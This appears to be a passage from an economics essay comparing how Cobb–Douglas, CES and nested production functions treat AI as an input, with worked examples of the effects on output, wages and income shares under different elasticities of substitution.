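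The essay's long-run argument adds a fixed input, such as land. If land has an exponent of 0.05, taken from capital's 0.35, the wage falls by 3 per cent when effective labour and capital both grow by 82 per cent, and by 29 per cent when both grow a thousandfold. Productivity growth could more than offset this fall for a long time, but the essay argues that physics limits how high productivity, A, can go. Its author guesses that the chance of wages below subsistence is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The mathematics is right, but the result depends on AI replacing people in all work, which the essay builds into its definition of AGI. The odds are a personal judgement about whether technology will improve fast enough to offset the scarcity of resources.

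### Published models that combine the two

Most published models apply perfect substitution to only part of the workforce. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* traces the device to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, in which capital replaces routine workers one for one but not non-routine workers. Its own final-goods function is

Y = A · (L_S + M)^a · L_C^b · L_F^c, with a + b + c = 1

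where L_S is the work that AI can do, L_C the work of people who can either build AI or work alongside it, and L_F all other work. There is no conventional capital; people make the AI.

In one of the paper's illustrations, each exponent is one third, each group has the same number of workers and only the L_C group can build AI. The paper's formulas imply that if AI becomes four times as productive as it was when firms first found it worth using, output rises by 16 per cent. The replaced group's wage falls by 54 per cent, the AI builders' wage rises by 86 per cent, and the remaining group's wage rises by 16 per cent, in line with output. AI's share of GDP rises from zero to 20 per cent. It can approach but never exceed one third, because that is the exponent on the work AI can do.

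Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, divide work by whether its results can be measured. Output is Cobb–Douglas in capital and effective labour, and effective labour is itself Cobb–Douglas in two kinds of work:

effective labour = (non-measurable work)^(1−a) · (T + s·M)^a

T is the time people spend on measurable tasks, M is the work of AI agents, and s is the fraction of that work that people can afford to check. Non-measurable work is mostly steering and verification, and only people do it. Agents' unchecked work adds nothing to output in this equation, and it uses up resources elsewhere in the model. A tenfold rise in M therefore adds nothing to output if s falls to a tenth of its previous value. The authors expect downward pressure on s because computing power grows faster than the supply of experienced people, but they do not estimate s.

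In both models, AI effectively has its own exponent once it has taken over the work it can do. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, this happens when s·M becomes so large that T hardly matters and the bracket is close to s·M alone. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, it happens when L_S reaches zero. From then on, AI's income share is constant and more AI raises the pay of the people doing everything else. So the separate-exponent form may describe the end of the process quite well for some kinds of work, even though it cannot describe the beginning.

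### Why economists choose Cobb–Douglas

Economists usually choose the Cobb-Douglas form for convenience. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* uses it because it gives simple formulas for wages and taxes, and finds that the effects have the same direction with CES functions. Catalini and colleagues also cite the long-run stability of factor shares.

There is some evidence, from research output rather than GDP, that Cobb–Douglas can handle a computing input. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) model the output of AI research as a function of computing capacity and the number of researchers. They took the exponent on computing, 0.20, from the share of income that research organisations do not spend on pay, and did not adjust it to fit the results. Computing capacity doubled about every two years, so an exponent of 0.20 implies that growth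 in computing doubled research output about every ten. Papers and patents did double about every ten years, but scores on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, which Douglas and Verstyuk attribute partly to having undercounted the computing power used for AI.

Stable factor shares in the past give less support to the Cobb-Douglas form than they appear to, because they concern capital and labour and are not evidence about σ between either of them and AI. They also don't establish that σ between capital and labour was 1. Korinek and colleagues set σ between tasks at 0.5 and still get a steady labour share in the absence of AI, because technical progress in their model makes labour more effective as fast as capital accumulates. The shares have not been very stable either, since the American labour share has declined. Prettner attributed about 14 per cent of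 that decline to automation, but Heer and Irmen's objection puts the figure in doubt. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which they do not offer as a forecast, the labour share drops from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030.

A more basic difficulty is that a new input's income share has to start at zero and grow, which a fixed γ rules out. A γ estimated from this year's spending on AI would have been too high ten years ago, and there is no reason to expect it to be right ten years from now. The additive form does let AI's share grow, from zero up to 1−α. With α at 0.35, the ceiling is 65 per cent of income, a figure that comes entirely from data on economies without AI.

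## AI in a CES function

In a CES function, the elasticity of substitution, σ, can take any value between 1, as in the separate-exponent form, and infinity, as in the additive form. It can also be below 1. Economists who use a CES function have to choose σ and decide which inputs share it.

### One elasticity for every pair

The simplest version adds an AI term to the normalised function with two inputs:

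Y = Y₀ · [s_K · (K/K₀)^ρ + s_L · (L/L₀)^ρ + s_M · (M/M₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the illustrative economy the weights are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. If only AI input changes, the capital and labour terms stay at 0.95 in total. Writing m for M/M₀,

Y/Y₀ = [0.95 + 0.05 · m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With hours unchanged, the wage changes by a factor of (Y/Y₀)^(1/σ).

| σ | Output, AI input tenfold | Output, AI input hundredfold | AI's income share, tenfold | Wage, tenfold |
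|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104.7 | 105 | 0.5% | +9.6% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 112.2 | 126 | 5.0% | +12.2% |
| 2 | 122.8 | 210 | 14.3% | +10.8% |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 145.0 | 595 | 34.5% | 0 |

A one per cent rise in AI input adds about 0.05 per cent to output in every row, but a tenfold rise adds almost ten times as much in the last row as in the first. Wages rise most in the middle rows. At σ = 0.5 output hardly grows, so workers have little growth to share, and at high σ most of the growth goes to suppliers of AI.

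When σ is above 1, the function can also describe an economy without AI, so AI's income share can start at zero and grow. At σ = 2, removing all AI from the illustrative economy lowers output from 100 to about 90.

### The ceiling when σ is below 1

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and m^ρ shrinks towards zero as AI input grows. The bracket falls towards 1 − s_M, so output approaches

Y/Y₀ = (1 − s_M)^(1/ρ)

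At σ = 0.5, output can rise to at most 1/0.95 times its starting level, a gain of 5.3 per cent, however much AI input grows. A tenfold rise in AI input raises output by 4.7 per cent. As AI becomes more plentiful, another unit adds almost nothing to output, the price of AI falls towards zero, and the supply of people and machines limits output.

The ceiling on output rises steeply as σ approaches 1. It is 23 per cent above the starting level at σ = 0.8, 59 per cent above it at σ = 0.9, and 160 times the starting level at σ = 0.99. The gains from AI therefore need not be small even if it is a gross complement. At σ = 0.9, a tenfold rise in AI input adds 10.8 per cent to output, slightly less than the Cobb–Douglas figure.

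The formula also gives strange results when AI input is cut. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that the quality-adjusted output of the American AI sector grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, or more than 400-fold over the two years. With σ = 0.5 and a 5 per cent share for AI, cutting AI input to a four-hundredth of its reference quantity cuts output from 100 to about 5. American output in 2023 was far more than 5 per cent of its 2025 level. A σ below 1 is therefore credible only if the weight on AI also changes as firms give it more tasks, so that an economy with little AI does not need much of it.

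### What a single elasticity rules out

In a one-level CES function, more AI cannot lower the wage, because more AI always raises output and the wage rises with output to the power 1/σ. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *The Future of Work and Capital*, uses such a function but concludes the opposite, that the human wage falls to zero as AGI capital grows without limit. The function's four inputs are human labour, AGI labour, conventional capital and AGI capital, which covers AI hardware and algorithms.

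The paper's own formula for the marginal product of human labour, however, implies that the wage grows without limit when σ is above 1. AGI capital comes to dominate the sum in the brackets, and the wage grows in proportion to AGI capital raised to the power 1 − ρ. When σ is below 1, the wage rises to a ceiling. Stiefenhofer is right that labour's share of income goes to zero when σ is above 1, but the wage can still rise if output grows fast enough.

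Stiefenhofer's measure of total factor productivity has a similar fault. It divides output by the sum of the four inputs, which adds hours of work to quantities of machinery, so the result depends on the units. Stiefenhofer predicts sustained productivity growth when σ is below 1. Under this definition, however, productivity would fall toward zero in that case, because output has an upper limit and the sum of the inputs does not.

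Giving AI two terms also risks counting the chips twice, because in Stiefenhofer's function the agents and the chips that run them each earn a separate return. When σ is above 1, the agents can even produce output with no chips.

A single elasticity also ties together relationships that have little to do with one another. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* tries values of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 because nobody knows how readily AI replaces people, and its welfare results depend on this parameter more than on any other. Each value also changes how readily conventional machines replace people, and therefore what the model implies about past investment in factories. In the illustrative economy, doubling conventional capital lowers its income share from 0.35 to 0.21 at σ = 0.5 and raises it to 0.45 at σ = 2.5.

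Economists can vary the elasticity of substitution across inputs by grouping them into nests. An inner function combines the inputs in a nest with one elasticity, and an outer function combines the nest with the remaining inputs using another. AI can then substitute for the other inputs in its nest more or less easily than the whole nest substitutes for the inputs outside it.

### AI grouped with labour

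Most economists who nest AI put it with labour and leave capital outside, in a Cobb–Douglas outer function:

Y = K^α · G^(1−α), with G = [(1 − b) · L^ρ + b · M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

G is the combined work of people and AI, b is a weight, and σ now applies only to people and AI. The wage is the value of a unit of G multiplied by the amount of G that one more hour adds:

- The value of a unit of G is (1 − α) · (K/G)^α. It falls as G grows, because each unit of work has less capital to go with it.
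- One more hour adds (1 − b) · (G/L)^(1−ρ) to G. This rises as G grows, because each hour has more AI alongside it.

Multiplying the two gives

w = (1 − α)(1 − b) · K^α · L^(ρ−1) · G^(1−ρ−α)

The AI input M appears only inside G, which always rises with M. More AI therefore raises the wage if and only if 1 − ρ exceeds α. Since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, the condition is **σ < 1/α**.

If α is one third, the threshold for σ is 3. AI is a gross substitute for labour whenever σ is above 1, so more AI lowers labour's share of income, but it still raises wages if σ is below 3. Yango's baseline has α = 0.33 and σ = 2, with AI accounting for about 14 per cent of firms' input costs. Ten per cent more AI raises output by 1.38 per cent and lowers labour's share by 1.03 per cent, so the wage rises by the difference, 0.35 per cent.

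*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* uses almost the same production function for its formal sector but treats σ = 1 as the threshold between AI that displaces workers and AI that helps them. That threshold is correct for labour's income share but not for firms' demand for labour. With capital fixed, cheaper AI raises the number of workers firms want at a given wage whenever σ is below 1/α. The paper considers values of σ from 0.8 to 1.6, which are all below 1/α unless α is 0.625 or more. When σ is below 1/α, any loss of formal jobs would have to come through the other channels in the model, such as consumers' demand for informal services.

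The threshold also depends on capital staying fixed. If capital grows in proportion to G, more AI raises the wage at any finite σ.

Yango also replaces the Cobb–Douglas outer function with a CES function whose elasticity is σ_o. As G grows by one per cent, its value now falls by s_K/σ_o per cent, where s_K is capital's current income share, and the condition becomes

σ < σ_o / s_K

With capital's share at 0.33, AI lowers wages if σ exceeds 2.42 when σ_o = 0.8, or 3.64 when σ_o = 1.2. Yango calls a σ that high empirically implausible, citing estimates of substitution between capital and labour, most of them between 0.4 and 0.7. But those estimates describe the outer function better than the inner one. If σ_o is 0.6, the threshold drops to 1.8, and AI lowers wages at Yango's own σ of 2. Yango notes that this happens when σ_o is below about two thirds, and most of the cited estimates are below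 that.

When σ_o is below 1, the threshold also moves as AI grows, because capital becomes relatively scarcer and its share rises. With σ_o = 0.8 and σ = 2, more AI at first raises wages in the illustrative economy, then lowers them once capital's share passes 0.40.

### AI grouped with skilled workers and equipment

Older research found that machinery tends to raise demand for skilled workers more than for other workers, a pattern called capital–skill complementarity. This suggests grouping AI, equipment and skilled workers in one nest, with a low elasticity of substitution within the nest and a higher one between the nest and other workers.

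Suppose skilled and other workers each earn 30 of the 60 that goes to labour in the illustrative economy. With σ = 0.5 inside this nest and 2 outside it, a tenfold rise in AI input raises skilled pay by 13 per cent and other workers' pay by 2 per cent. This pattern reflects decades in which machines did routine work and people exercised judgement. Today's AI also does much of the work that requires judgement, so the elasticities may be the other way round. If they are, the same rise in AI input lowers skilled pay by 5 per cent and raises other workers' pay by 47 per cent.

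*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) splits cognitive workers instead. Its function for a single firm has capital in one group, manual workers and robots in another, and cognitive work in a third:

cognitive work = L_R + φ · L_A · M

Here L_R is routine cognitive labour and L_A is the labour of people whose work AI can augment, both adjusted for skill. The multiplier φ depends on the amount of AI and on how the firm designs its workplaces. AI is useless without augmentable workers, and it substitutes for routine ones. As long as φ · M rises with M, more AI makes cognitive work more plentiful and cheaper. Each routine worker still produces the same amount of it as before, so routine workers' pay falls.

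Multiplying L_A by M implies that augmentable workers produce nothing without AI, which is implausible because they worked without it until a few years ago. Doubling every input also quadruples L_A · M, so the function has increasing returns unless φ halves. With increasing returns, paying every input its marginal product would cost more than the firm's whole output, so income shares could no longer be used as output elasticities.

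### Cognitive work and physical work

Another approach divides work by what it does to the world. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, write output as

Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1 − τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the output of a physical sector that uses machines and workers, I is the output of an intelligence sector that uses AI and workers, and τ is a weight. Workers move freely between the two sectors. AI easily replaces workers in the intelligence sector (σ = 2.2). σ is 0.6 between the two sectors, and also between machines and workers in the physical sector. For example, AI can improve teaching materials, but somebody still has to run the classroom.

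Because σ between the sectors is below 1, output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) · P as AI grows, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. They see it as an answer to predictions of explosive growth. With their baseline values, though, the ceiling is about six times the output reached when machines do 14 per cent of intelligence tasks, their rough figure for 2018, and about three times the output reached when automation is complete. The one-level function with σ = 0.5 allowed a gain of only 5 per cent because AI had 5 per cent of income. The possible gain is larger here because the whole intelligence sector can expand, that sector has a weight of 0.8, and the workers it releases raise the ceiling by moving into physical work.

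Kording and Marinescu assumed these numbers rather than estimating them. They took the 0.6 between sectors from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing because they had no direct measurement, and they chose τ = 0.2 to illustrate a wage path that rises and then falls. With τ = 0.35, the wage keeps rising.

They also cite evidence that extra intelligence has had modest effects so far. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, and a 2024 American survey found a saving of 1.4 per cent across all workers. But light use would produce small gains at any value of σ. Information technology is a better test because computing costs fell enormously. Its contribution to growth peaked at about one percentage point a year, which is compatible with saturation but also with a high σ and a small starting share.

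Their wage results depend on whether AI takes over more tasks or becomes more plentiful. If the automated share rises while the stock of AI stays the same, wages rise at first, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock also doubles every six months over a five-year automation period, wages rise throughout and then level off. When σ between the sectors is 1.33 and the stock doubles every two years, wages fall before automation is complete and afterwards grow without limit.

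In *Hardware and Software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) similarly divide production into "hardware", the physical action supplied by people and machines, and "software", the instructions supplied by people and programs. They assume a σ between 0 and 1 for the two, because neither is useful without the other, and treat people and machines as substitutes within each. They divide each worker's labour into physical and mental work, whereas Kording and Marinescu assign whole jobs to a sector and count surgery and classroom teaching as physical because someone has to be there. Either split is hard to measure. Kording and Marinescu put physical workers at 30 per cent of the workforce if the test is whether a job needs feet or legs, while manual occupations make up 44 per cent of employment.

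Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the hardware–software function to compare two versions of the cognitive nest. If AI and people are complements, because some thinking is hard to automate, human thinking limits output however much computing power firms add. If they are substitutes, software can grow with computing power and human thinking no longer limits output.

In the second version, AI and people are substitutes in cognitive work, and physical action complements that work, as in Kording and Marinescu's model. But Growiec and Prettner find no ceiling on output. They leave out human physical labour and let machines accumulate along with computing power, so physical action can grow too. Kording and Marinescu hold physical capital fixed, arguing that it grows far more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to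 about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of a given AI task has lately been halving about every six months. Whether output has a ceiling depends on whether people can build robots fast enough, and both papers assume an answer rather than derive one.

### The same elasticities in four groupings

The rows below differ only in how the inputs are grouped. Each uses the illustrative economy, with labour's 60 again split equally between skilled and other workers. AI input rises tenfold and the other inputs stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution is 2 within AI's nest and 0.5 between the nest and the inputs outside it.

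| AI shares a nest with | Output | Skilled pay | Other workers' pay | Output ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 120.8 | −8% | −8% | 286 |
| Capital | 117.9 | +39% | +39% | 167 |
| Capital and skilled workers | 121.2 | −5% | +47% | 333 |
| Skilled workers only | 117.1 | −39% | +37% | 154 |

The four outputs lie within about four points of one another, but skilled workers lose 39 per cent of their pay in one grouping and gain 39 per cent in another. AI lowers the pay of workers in its own nest when it replaces them easily and the nest does not easily replace other inputs. It then raises the pay of workers outside the nest, who have become relatively scarce. If workers could change occupation, as they can in Kording and Marinescu's model, the gap between the two groups would narrow.

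The ceilings on output differ much more than the outputs after a tenfold rise. When the elasticity outside the nest is 0.5, the ceiling equals starting output divided by the income share of the inputs outside the nest. If only the less skilled workers, who earn 0.30 of income, are outside, output can more than triple. If capital is outside too, output can rise by at most 54 per cent.

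## Human efficiency and AI efficiency

AI input can rise tenfold because firms run ten times as many agents or because each agent gets ten times as much done. Economists separate the two by putting a multiplier on each input:

Y = Y₀ · [s_K · (K/K₀)^ρ + s_L · (E_H·L/L₀)^ρ + s_M · (E_A·M/M₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E_H is the work a person does in an hour, and E_A is the work one unit of AI input does. Both are measured relative to the reference point, where they equal one. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* uses the same two multipliers, plus a third in front of the bracket for total factor productivity.

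E_A and M appear only as a product, so doubling the number of agents raises output as much as doubling their speed. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, consider an occupation that uses ten units of software and ten of human skill to write reports. An AI upgrade that doubles the software's efficiency raises output from 10 reports to 13.3 if σ is 0.5, and to 14.8 if σ is 5. Adding ten more units of the old software would have the same effect.

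Wages are also the same in both cases, but the price of an agent differs. In the illustrative economy with σ = 0.5 for every pair of inputs, doubling E_A·M cuts total payments for AI from 5 to 2.6. The payment per agent falls by 47 per cent if the number of agents is unchanged and by 74 per cent if it has doubled. Doubling the number of agents also requires twice as many chips.

Whether an improvement in AI belongs in E_A or M depends on the unit used to measure M. Faster chips raise M if economists count operations per second, but they raise E_A if economists count chips. Edhan and Hellman avoid this choice by defining artificial labour as effective capacity, so that both more AI and better AI raise M. This works in theory, but economists can't measure effective capacity without first measuring efficiency. Yango keeps a separate multiplier, φ. When AI and people are perfect substitutes,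 one unit of AI capital displaces φ units of labour, so φ is the ratio E_A/E_H.

### When more agents are not the same as faster agents

If a quarter of a job must be done in sequence and agents can split the rest, eight agents finish it 2.9 times as fast as one, while a single agent working eight times as fast finishes it in an eighth of the time. Adding more agents can never make the job more than four times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) applies it to AI agents, citing experiments in which additional agents saved less and less time as their number rose from two to eight.

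The limit applies to the time each job takes, not the number of jobs, so eight agents on eight separate jobs still do eight times as much in a month as one agent. The limit reduces annual output only where one job has to wait for another, as in a research programme where each experiment depends on the last.

Coordination also takes up some of the agents' work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) compares teams of 1 to 32 agents that each wrote the same eight web applications. It treats eight agents as the efficient team size, because tokens per agent fell until teams reached about that size and then rose. But tokens per agent makes large teams look more efficient than they are, since total tokens for the same applications kept rising as teams grew. If M is counted in tokens, E_A therefore fell with team size, unless larger teams wrote better applications,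 which the experiment did not measure.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, instead gave teams and single agents the same total compute. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. The same M thus had an E_A between 0.3 and 1.8 times the single agent's, depending on the task and how the agents were organised. The study used 2025 models, and the statistical model fitted to its results explains only about 37 per cent of the variation, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

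The value of AI agents also depends on how many mistakes they make. In the same experiments, errors grew 17-fold when agents worked independently and 4-fold when a coordinator checked their work before combining it. Where people do the checking, as in the model by Catalini and colleagues, doubling either the number of agents or their speed doubles the work to be checked. Reducing agents' mistakes is worth more than either, a difference that a single efficiency multiplier cannot capture.

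### Compute, quality and the range of tasks

People call AI more efficient when it does the same work with less compute, does the work better, or does work it could not do before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sorts these into two quantities. Efficiency is useful output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, which is E_A when M is measured in compute. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, which is the automated share β.

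Tadepalli's subject is AI research, not GDP, but the function has a familiar form. If L researchers and M units of compute work on many tasks that are gross complements, research output is

R = [β^(1/σ) · (E_A·M)^ρ + (1 − β)^(1/σ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

provided there is enough compute for the automated tasks. If β is too large for that, researchers return to some of those tasks and R is simply L + E_A·M. The table uses Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 and sets the output of the researchers alone at 1.

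| E_A·M | Automated share β | Research output | AI's income share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 32.5 | 34% |

With half the tasks automated, a tenfold gain in AI efficiency raises output by only about a quarter, because the tasks people still do limit production. Output cannot exceed 5.9 however efficient AI becomes. Greater AI capability also has a limited effect if efficiency stays fixed. With E_A·M at 10, output cannot exceed 11 however many tasks AI can do, because the same compute must be spread across all of them. Gains in capability and efficiency also move AI's income share in opposite directions.

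Tadepalli therefore gives AI efficiency and the share of tasks that only people can do different elasticities. A one per cent rise in the general level of AI technology raises AI efficiency, E_A, by η per cent and shrinks the human-only share by μ per cent. AI research can keep speeding up on fixed compute and staff only if both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the required factor of two, and cuts the human-only share by a factor of 2.5, far more than required. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 per cent.

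The efficiency figure is shaky because Tadepalli's four sources disagree. One, based on the prices of openly available models, implies that the compute needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work at any scale of training, implies a total gain of 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023.

The capability figure rests on a bolder assumption. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, counted as the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than this and none that is longer, and infers from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the remaining work. At that pace, the work that only people can do would shrink by 92 per cent a year, leaving less than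 a thousandth of it after three years. That is hard to believe when laboratories have been expanding their research staffs quickly, so something other than length must keep a good deal of work with people.

Quality is the hardest of the three to classify. Tadepalli counts better work on the same task as efficiency, whereas Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in an earlier study of the same question, count it as capability. The reason to separate capability from efficiency is that quantity can't always replace ability. If research depended only on total effective effort, enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli concedes that the model still allows this substitution within a single task, where an excellent answer counts the same as several adequate ones. That is reasonable for customer queries but much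 less so for a proof or a surgical plan.

### Why one ratio misleads

If AI's efficiency varies by task, so does E_A/E_H, and an average over tasks can mislead badly. Suppose closing a business deal takes one contract draft and one negotiation, and 100 hours of human labour are available. A person can do either task in an hour. An hour of compute produces four drafts or a quarter of a negotiation, so E_A/E_H is 4 in drafting and 0.25 in negotiation.

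| Hours of compute | Deals | Deals added by one more hour of compute | Deals added by one more hour of labour | Deals if E_A/E_H were 4 in both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 2 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 100 | 118 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 329 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 2,050 |

While compute is scarce, AI only drafts, people do the rest of the drafting, and an hour of compute is worth four hours of labour. Once there are more than 25 hours of compute, AI can do all the drafting and people only negotiate. Any extra compute then goes to negotiation, which AI does badly, so an hour of labour is worth four hours of compute. An economist who estimated the ratio while compute was scarce and assumed it stayed constant would predict more than twice the true output at 100 hours of compute and six times the true output at 1,000.

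People negotiate because they have a comparative advantage in it, which does not require being better at it than AI. If AI became eight times as productive at both tasks, it would complete two negotiations an hour to a person's one. People would still negotiate, because AI's lead in drafting would be 16 times its lead in negotiating. Their pay at 100 hours of compute would still be 0.94 deals an hour.

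Pay does change when AI improves at only one task. It rises to 0.98 if AI becomes four times as good at drafting, but falls to 0.80 if AI becomes four times as good at negotiating, even though deals rise from 118 to 160. A single E_A cannot distinguish these cases, which is one reason economists such as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give each task its own productivities.

### Pricing a worker in compute

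The hour of labour worth four hours of compute is an instance of a more general measure. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI can do all work, given enough compute. Each kind of work needs a certain amount of compute to replicate an hour of a person's effort, and people with a given skill can do some kinds of work and not others. Their compute-equivalent units, or CEU, are the compute needed to replicate them in the most compute-hungry work they can do. Once compute is abundant, the wage is

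wage = (output from one more unit of compute) × CEU

In the example, replicating an hour of drafting takes a quarter of an hour of compute, and replicating an hour of negotiation takes four hours. Someone who can do both has a CEU of 4. One more hour of compute adds 0.235 deals, so an hour of that person's time earns 4 × 0.235 = 0.94 deals, as in the table. Someone who can only draft has a CEU of 0.25 and earns 0.06 deals an hour. People earn the value of the compute they save, so their pay depends on which work they can do that takes the most compute to replicate.

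Total output then equals the output from one more unit of compute multiplied by the sum of the economy's compute and its workers' total CEU. With 100 hours of compute and a total CEU of 400, output is 0.235 × (100 + 400) = 118 deals. This is the additive form again, but it converts people into compute instead of AI into labour hours. It holds whatever function originally combined the tasks. Labour's share of income tends to zero as compute grows.

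Pay does not fall to zero, though. Restrepo proves that total wages are at least as high as in the economy without AI, where people in the example earned 0.5 deals an hour. If AI lowered total wages, a group of workers could leave, produce as they did before, and earn more. The argument depends on compute and labour being the only scarce inputs, because workers who left would otherwise have to compete for land and energy.

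The cap on wages is easier to dispute. Restrepo's model keeps pay below the cost of the compute that could do the job, even where firms leave work to people, as they might in hospitality or the arts. The model assumes that more compute can make up for the lack of a "human touch". Restrepo asks who would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any time. Many people might not, but if some customers specifically want a person to provide the service, no finite amount of compute can replicate it, and the cap no longer applies to the people who provide it.

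Nobody has measured CEU for real occupations. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, those computers could have replaced between 1,000 and 100,000 people. But wages would depend on how much compute an actual program needs, which may be very different from what a brain uses.

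### Augmentation and double counting

AI that helps people do their own work raises E_H, an effect economists call augmentation. But firms also pay for this AI, so it may already be counted in M.

Suppose that firms in the Cobb–Douglas version of the illustrative economy double their AI input, M, by buying assistants for their staff. Output rises by 3.5 per cent. A researcher who timed the staff would find them doing about 6 per cent more work an hour, and an economist might record this as a 6 per cent rise in E_H. With labour's exponent at 0.60, that rise alone would increase output by 3.5 per cent. If the economist also doubles M, the predicted gain is 7.2 per cent, about twice the true one.

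An economist can count the gain from AI assistants consistently in two ways. One is to keep the assistants in M and raise E_H only by the gains people would keep with the assistants switched off, such as skills they learned from using them. The other is to put the whole gain in E_H, take the assistants out of M, and subtract the suppliers' fees from output.

Edhan and Hellman use a^(θ/ρ) in place of E_H. They treat a, the AI that helps people, as a stock separate from artificial labour, which avoids double counting if firms buy the two kinds of AI separately. However, they divide all income between capital, people and artificial labour, so the owner of a earns nothing from it directly, unlike the owner of an assistant sold by subscription.

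The same model may draft one email for a person to edit and answer the next on its own. Steele and Cruz describe a measure, built on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, that gives a task half weight when a person stays in control throughout and full weight when AI does it alone. Such records could help economists split AI use between E_H and M, but the half weight is a convention, not an estimate of how much of the work AI did.

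### How efficiency changes income shares

Write S_M for AI's current income share, to distinguish it from the weight s_M at the reference point. With one elasticity for every pair of inputs, multiplying AI's marginal product by M/Y gives

S_M = s_M · [E_A · (M/M₀) / (Y/Y₀)]^ρ

A one per cent rise in E_A raises output by S_M per cent, so the term in brackets rises by 1 − S_M per cent and AI's share changes by ρ · (1 − S_M) per cent. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so AI's share falls as E_A rises. In the illustrative economy, doubling E_A with M fixed lowers AI's share from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent if σ is 0.5, and raises it to 6.9 per cent if σ is 2.

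Firms would probably not keep M fixed, since a rise in E_A gives them more AI work for the same money. Suppose they can rent any amount of compute at a constant price, with hours and machines unchanged. If σ is 0.5, doubling E_A leads them to rent 28 per cent less compute, because they want less than twice as much AI work and each chip now does twice as much. AI's share falls to 3.5 per cent. If σ is 2, they rent 2.2 times as much compute and AI's share doubles. The second case is Jevons's paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that using a fuel more efficiently can increase consumption of it.

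The same rule applies to augmentation. With the other inputs fixed, a one per cent rise in E_H changes the hourly wage by 1 − (1 − S_L)/σ per cent, where S_L is labour's current share. That share is 0.60 in the illustrative economy, so wages fall if σ is below 0.40. People do more in an hour, but the price of what they do falls by a larger percentage.

Spending on AI has risen in recent years as AI has become more efficient. This could mean that σ is above 1, or that σ is below 1 and AI has taken on more tasks, since a rise in β raises AI's share. Total spending alone is not enough to tell which is true.

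### Separating efficiency from substitution

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that this difficulty is general. Data on one economy's output, inputs and prices cannot separate σ from biased changes in efficiency, meaning changes that favour one input over another. A production function with a different σ and a different history of efficiency always fits the same data equally well.

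The CES function shows why. Solving the share equation for efficiency gives

E_A = [(Y/Y₀) / (M/M₀)] · (S_M/s_M)^(1/ρ)

Equations of the same form give E_H and the efficiency of capital. An economist can choose any σ other than 1, work out the three efficiencies for each year, and reproduce output and every income share exactly. Each year adds three observations and three unknowns, so no data remain to test σ.

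Suppose that AI input in the illustrative economy rises tenfold over some years, output rises by 10 per cent, and AI's share rises from 5 to 10 per cent. Each row below fits these data exactly. The last two columns show what happens if AI input then rises tenfold again and nothing else changes.

| Assumed σ | Implied change in E_A | Further gain in output | AI's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
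| 0.5 | falls by 94% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.25 | rises 3.5-fold | 33% | 15% |
| 2 | falls by 56% | 48% | 26% |

To choose between the rows, economists have to assume something about efficiency or find other data. The simplest assumption is that efficiency grows equally for every input. *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) reports that a large literature has estimated σ on that basis. Other economists let efficiencies grow at different but constant rates. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) reports that estimates of σ between capital and labour vary widely. A 1976 study that assumed neutral progress estimated 1, and later studies that allowed for bias estimated 0.5 to 0.9. Of two studies that did not control for bias, one estimated 1.25 and the other 1.3 to 1.6.

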